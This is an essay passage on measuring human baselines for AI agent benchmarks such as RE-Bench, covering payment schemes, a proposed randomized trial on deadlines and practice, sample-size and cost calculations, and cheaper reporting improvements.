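*ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological tasks for agents, paid biologists a flat $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours. The evaluators checked for AI use by taking screenshots and comparing submissions with answers from AI models. A flat fee keeps costs predictable but rewards speed, because a biologist earns $100 an hour by finishing in two hours but only $40 an hour by taking all five. A flat fee would work poorly for RE-Bench, where people spend the later hours improving a solution that already works.

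Low pay also affects who takes part. METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour for its second productivity study, which probably made recruitment harder. It suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay.

### A trial for the RE-Bench question

To find out how much of the RE-Bench pattern comes from its design, evaluators could randomly assign experts to four groups. Everyone would know their time limit from the start.

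| | Two-hour limit | Eight-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | Group A | Group B |
| Practice task on the same platform the day before | Group C | Group D |

Bonuses depend only on the score at the end of the announced time limit. The platform also records the best score by two hours in groups B and D, though participants in those groups aren't asked for a good result by then. If group A scores higher at two hours than group B, the announced deadline caused the difference. If group C scores higher than group A, practice helped.

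Agents receive the same announced limits as people and make many attempts under each limit. For both groups, evaluators report the average score of a single attempt and the best score from *k* attempts, with the same *k*. Each human attempt comes from a different person. Anyone who gives up stays in the results with the score they had reached, so the averages do not depend on who was willing to continue.

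The experts work without AI because the trial is about skill. Even if the people who agree to this are unusual, random assignment spreads them evenly across the groups, so this should bias the differences between groups much less than the scores themselves.

METR's February update notes that assigning each person to one condition detects effects less well than splitting each person's tasks between conditions, because people differ so much. Here, evaluators could have each expert do one task under each time limit, but the first task would then serve as practice for the second, and practice is one of the things the trial is meant to measure.

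With more money, evaluators could add groups that cannot see their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this with two models on four tasks. The models' computing ratios fell to 49 and 40 per cent of their usual values, although neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. No experts attempted this version, so nobody knows whether their results would have fallen less.

### How many people the trial needs

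Suppose two groups have *n* people each and individual scores have a standard deviation of *σ*. The difference between the groups' averages then has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). At the 5 per cent level, evaluators count a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of this, called 80 per cent power, the true difference *δ* must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total:

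*δ* = 2.80 × *σ*√(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 2 × (2.80 × *σ* / *δ*)²

If *σ* were 0.4 and *δ* were 0.2, the formula would give 62.7, so each group would need 63 people. On the fine-tuning script, a *δ* of 0.2 would be the difference between runtimes of 168 and 133 seconds. A group whose members each worked eight hours would work 504 hours in total. The required group size depends heavily on the inputs.

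| Standard deviation | Difference to detect | People per group | Hours in an eight-hour group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 16 | 128 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 63 | 504 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | About 250 | About 2,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 142 | 1,136 |

A small pilot would replace the guessed standard deviation with a measured one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting evaluations, lists a pilot among the steps to take before the main test.

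Four groups of 63 would require 252 people and 1,260 hours, not counting practice sessions. If the effects of practice and deadlines simply add up, evaluators can combine groups and need only 32 people in each, or 128 people and 640 hours in total. A total of 128 people is close to the median of 110 participants in the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Testing whether practice helps more when time is short would take about 126 people per group, because evaluators would be comparing two differences instead of two averages.

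Splitting 63 people across seven tasks puts nine on each, which is also enough to estimate best-of-four. But more people cannot make up for having few tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn found that differences between their eight tasks caused most of the uncertainty in their results.

Suppose the effect of a deadline varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2. Generalizing from seven tasks to such tasks as a whole then adds a standard error of 0.2/√7, or about 0.076, to the 0.071 from having 63 people per group. The combined standard error is about 0.104 (the square root of the sum of their squares), which reduces the chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 from 80 per cent to roughly 50 per cent.

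### Cost and shelf life

The table shows wages alone, at rates that evaluators have paid and at the $80 used in earlier examples.

| Hourly wage | One eight-hour group (504 hours) | Smaller trial (640 hours) | Full trial (1,260 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50, METR's minimum | $25,200 | $32,000 | $63,000 |
| $80, illustrative | $40,320 | $51,200 | $100,800 |
| $119, TasteVal | $59,976 | $76,160 | $149,940 |
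| $150, METR's first productivity study | $75,600 | $96,000 | $189,000 |

Bonuses, recruitment and practice would add to this. Hardware would add less, since an H100 costs about $2.50 an hour at Jaffe and Sherburn's rate, though some tasks need several GPUs. The total is high but not extraordinary. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the METR paper says its human baselines cost over $150,000. TasteVal's expert runs cost an average of $9,123 each, about 32 times as much as a run with Opus 5.5.

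The objection about cost is much stronger for longer tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000. At that rate, attempts by a group of 63 would cost over half a million dollars. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take weeks away from their jobs.

New models could make the results out of date before they are published. This is a serious problem for uplift trials, which need new participants to test each new model, but it matters less here because the scores of people working without AI do not depend on the latest model. Evaluators can run each new agent on the same tasks and compare it with the old human curves, provided the tasks stay out of training data. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks private for this reason.

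Such a trial would need harder tasks than RE-Bench's, which are probably too easy now that recent agents nearly always reach the human average. Its most lasting results would be estimates of the deadline and practice effects, which other evaluators could use to judge their own baselines. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and scoring rule, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes. It would therefore be worth paying for one careful trial, but not for repeating it with every new benchmark.

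### Cheaper improvements

Evaluators can improve existing comparisons without recruiting anybody. The most useful step is to publish the data for every attempt, including the score over time, the hours worked, the person's background and the tools they used. Readers could then calculate averages, medians and best-of-k, and estimate the standard deviation in the sample-size formula instead of guessing it.

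Open data also helps people correct mistakes. The contributor who wrote the notes on METR's paper reproduced its main results, then repeated the analysis using only tasks that METR had kept private. The forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks seemed to move to 2039. METR staff pointed out that this selection had removed all the easiest tasks, which made the trend very unreliable. When the short private tasks were restored, the forecast returned to about 2030, close to the original.

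Evaluators can report more than one human standard from the same data. RE-Bench compares agents with the average expert score and a reference solution. Adding the median and best expert scores on each task would show whether an agent had outperformed a typical expert or every expert tested.

Finally, evaluators can limit their claims to what they measured. On RE-Bench, for example, they could say that the best of four experts, each working for eight hours, beat the best of the agents' shorter attempts, rather than that experts beat agents at 32 hours.
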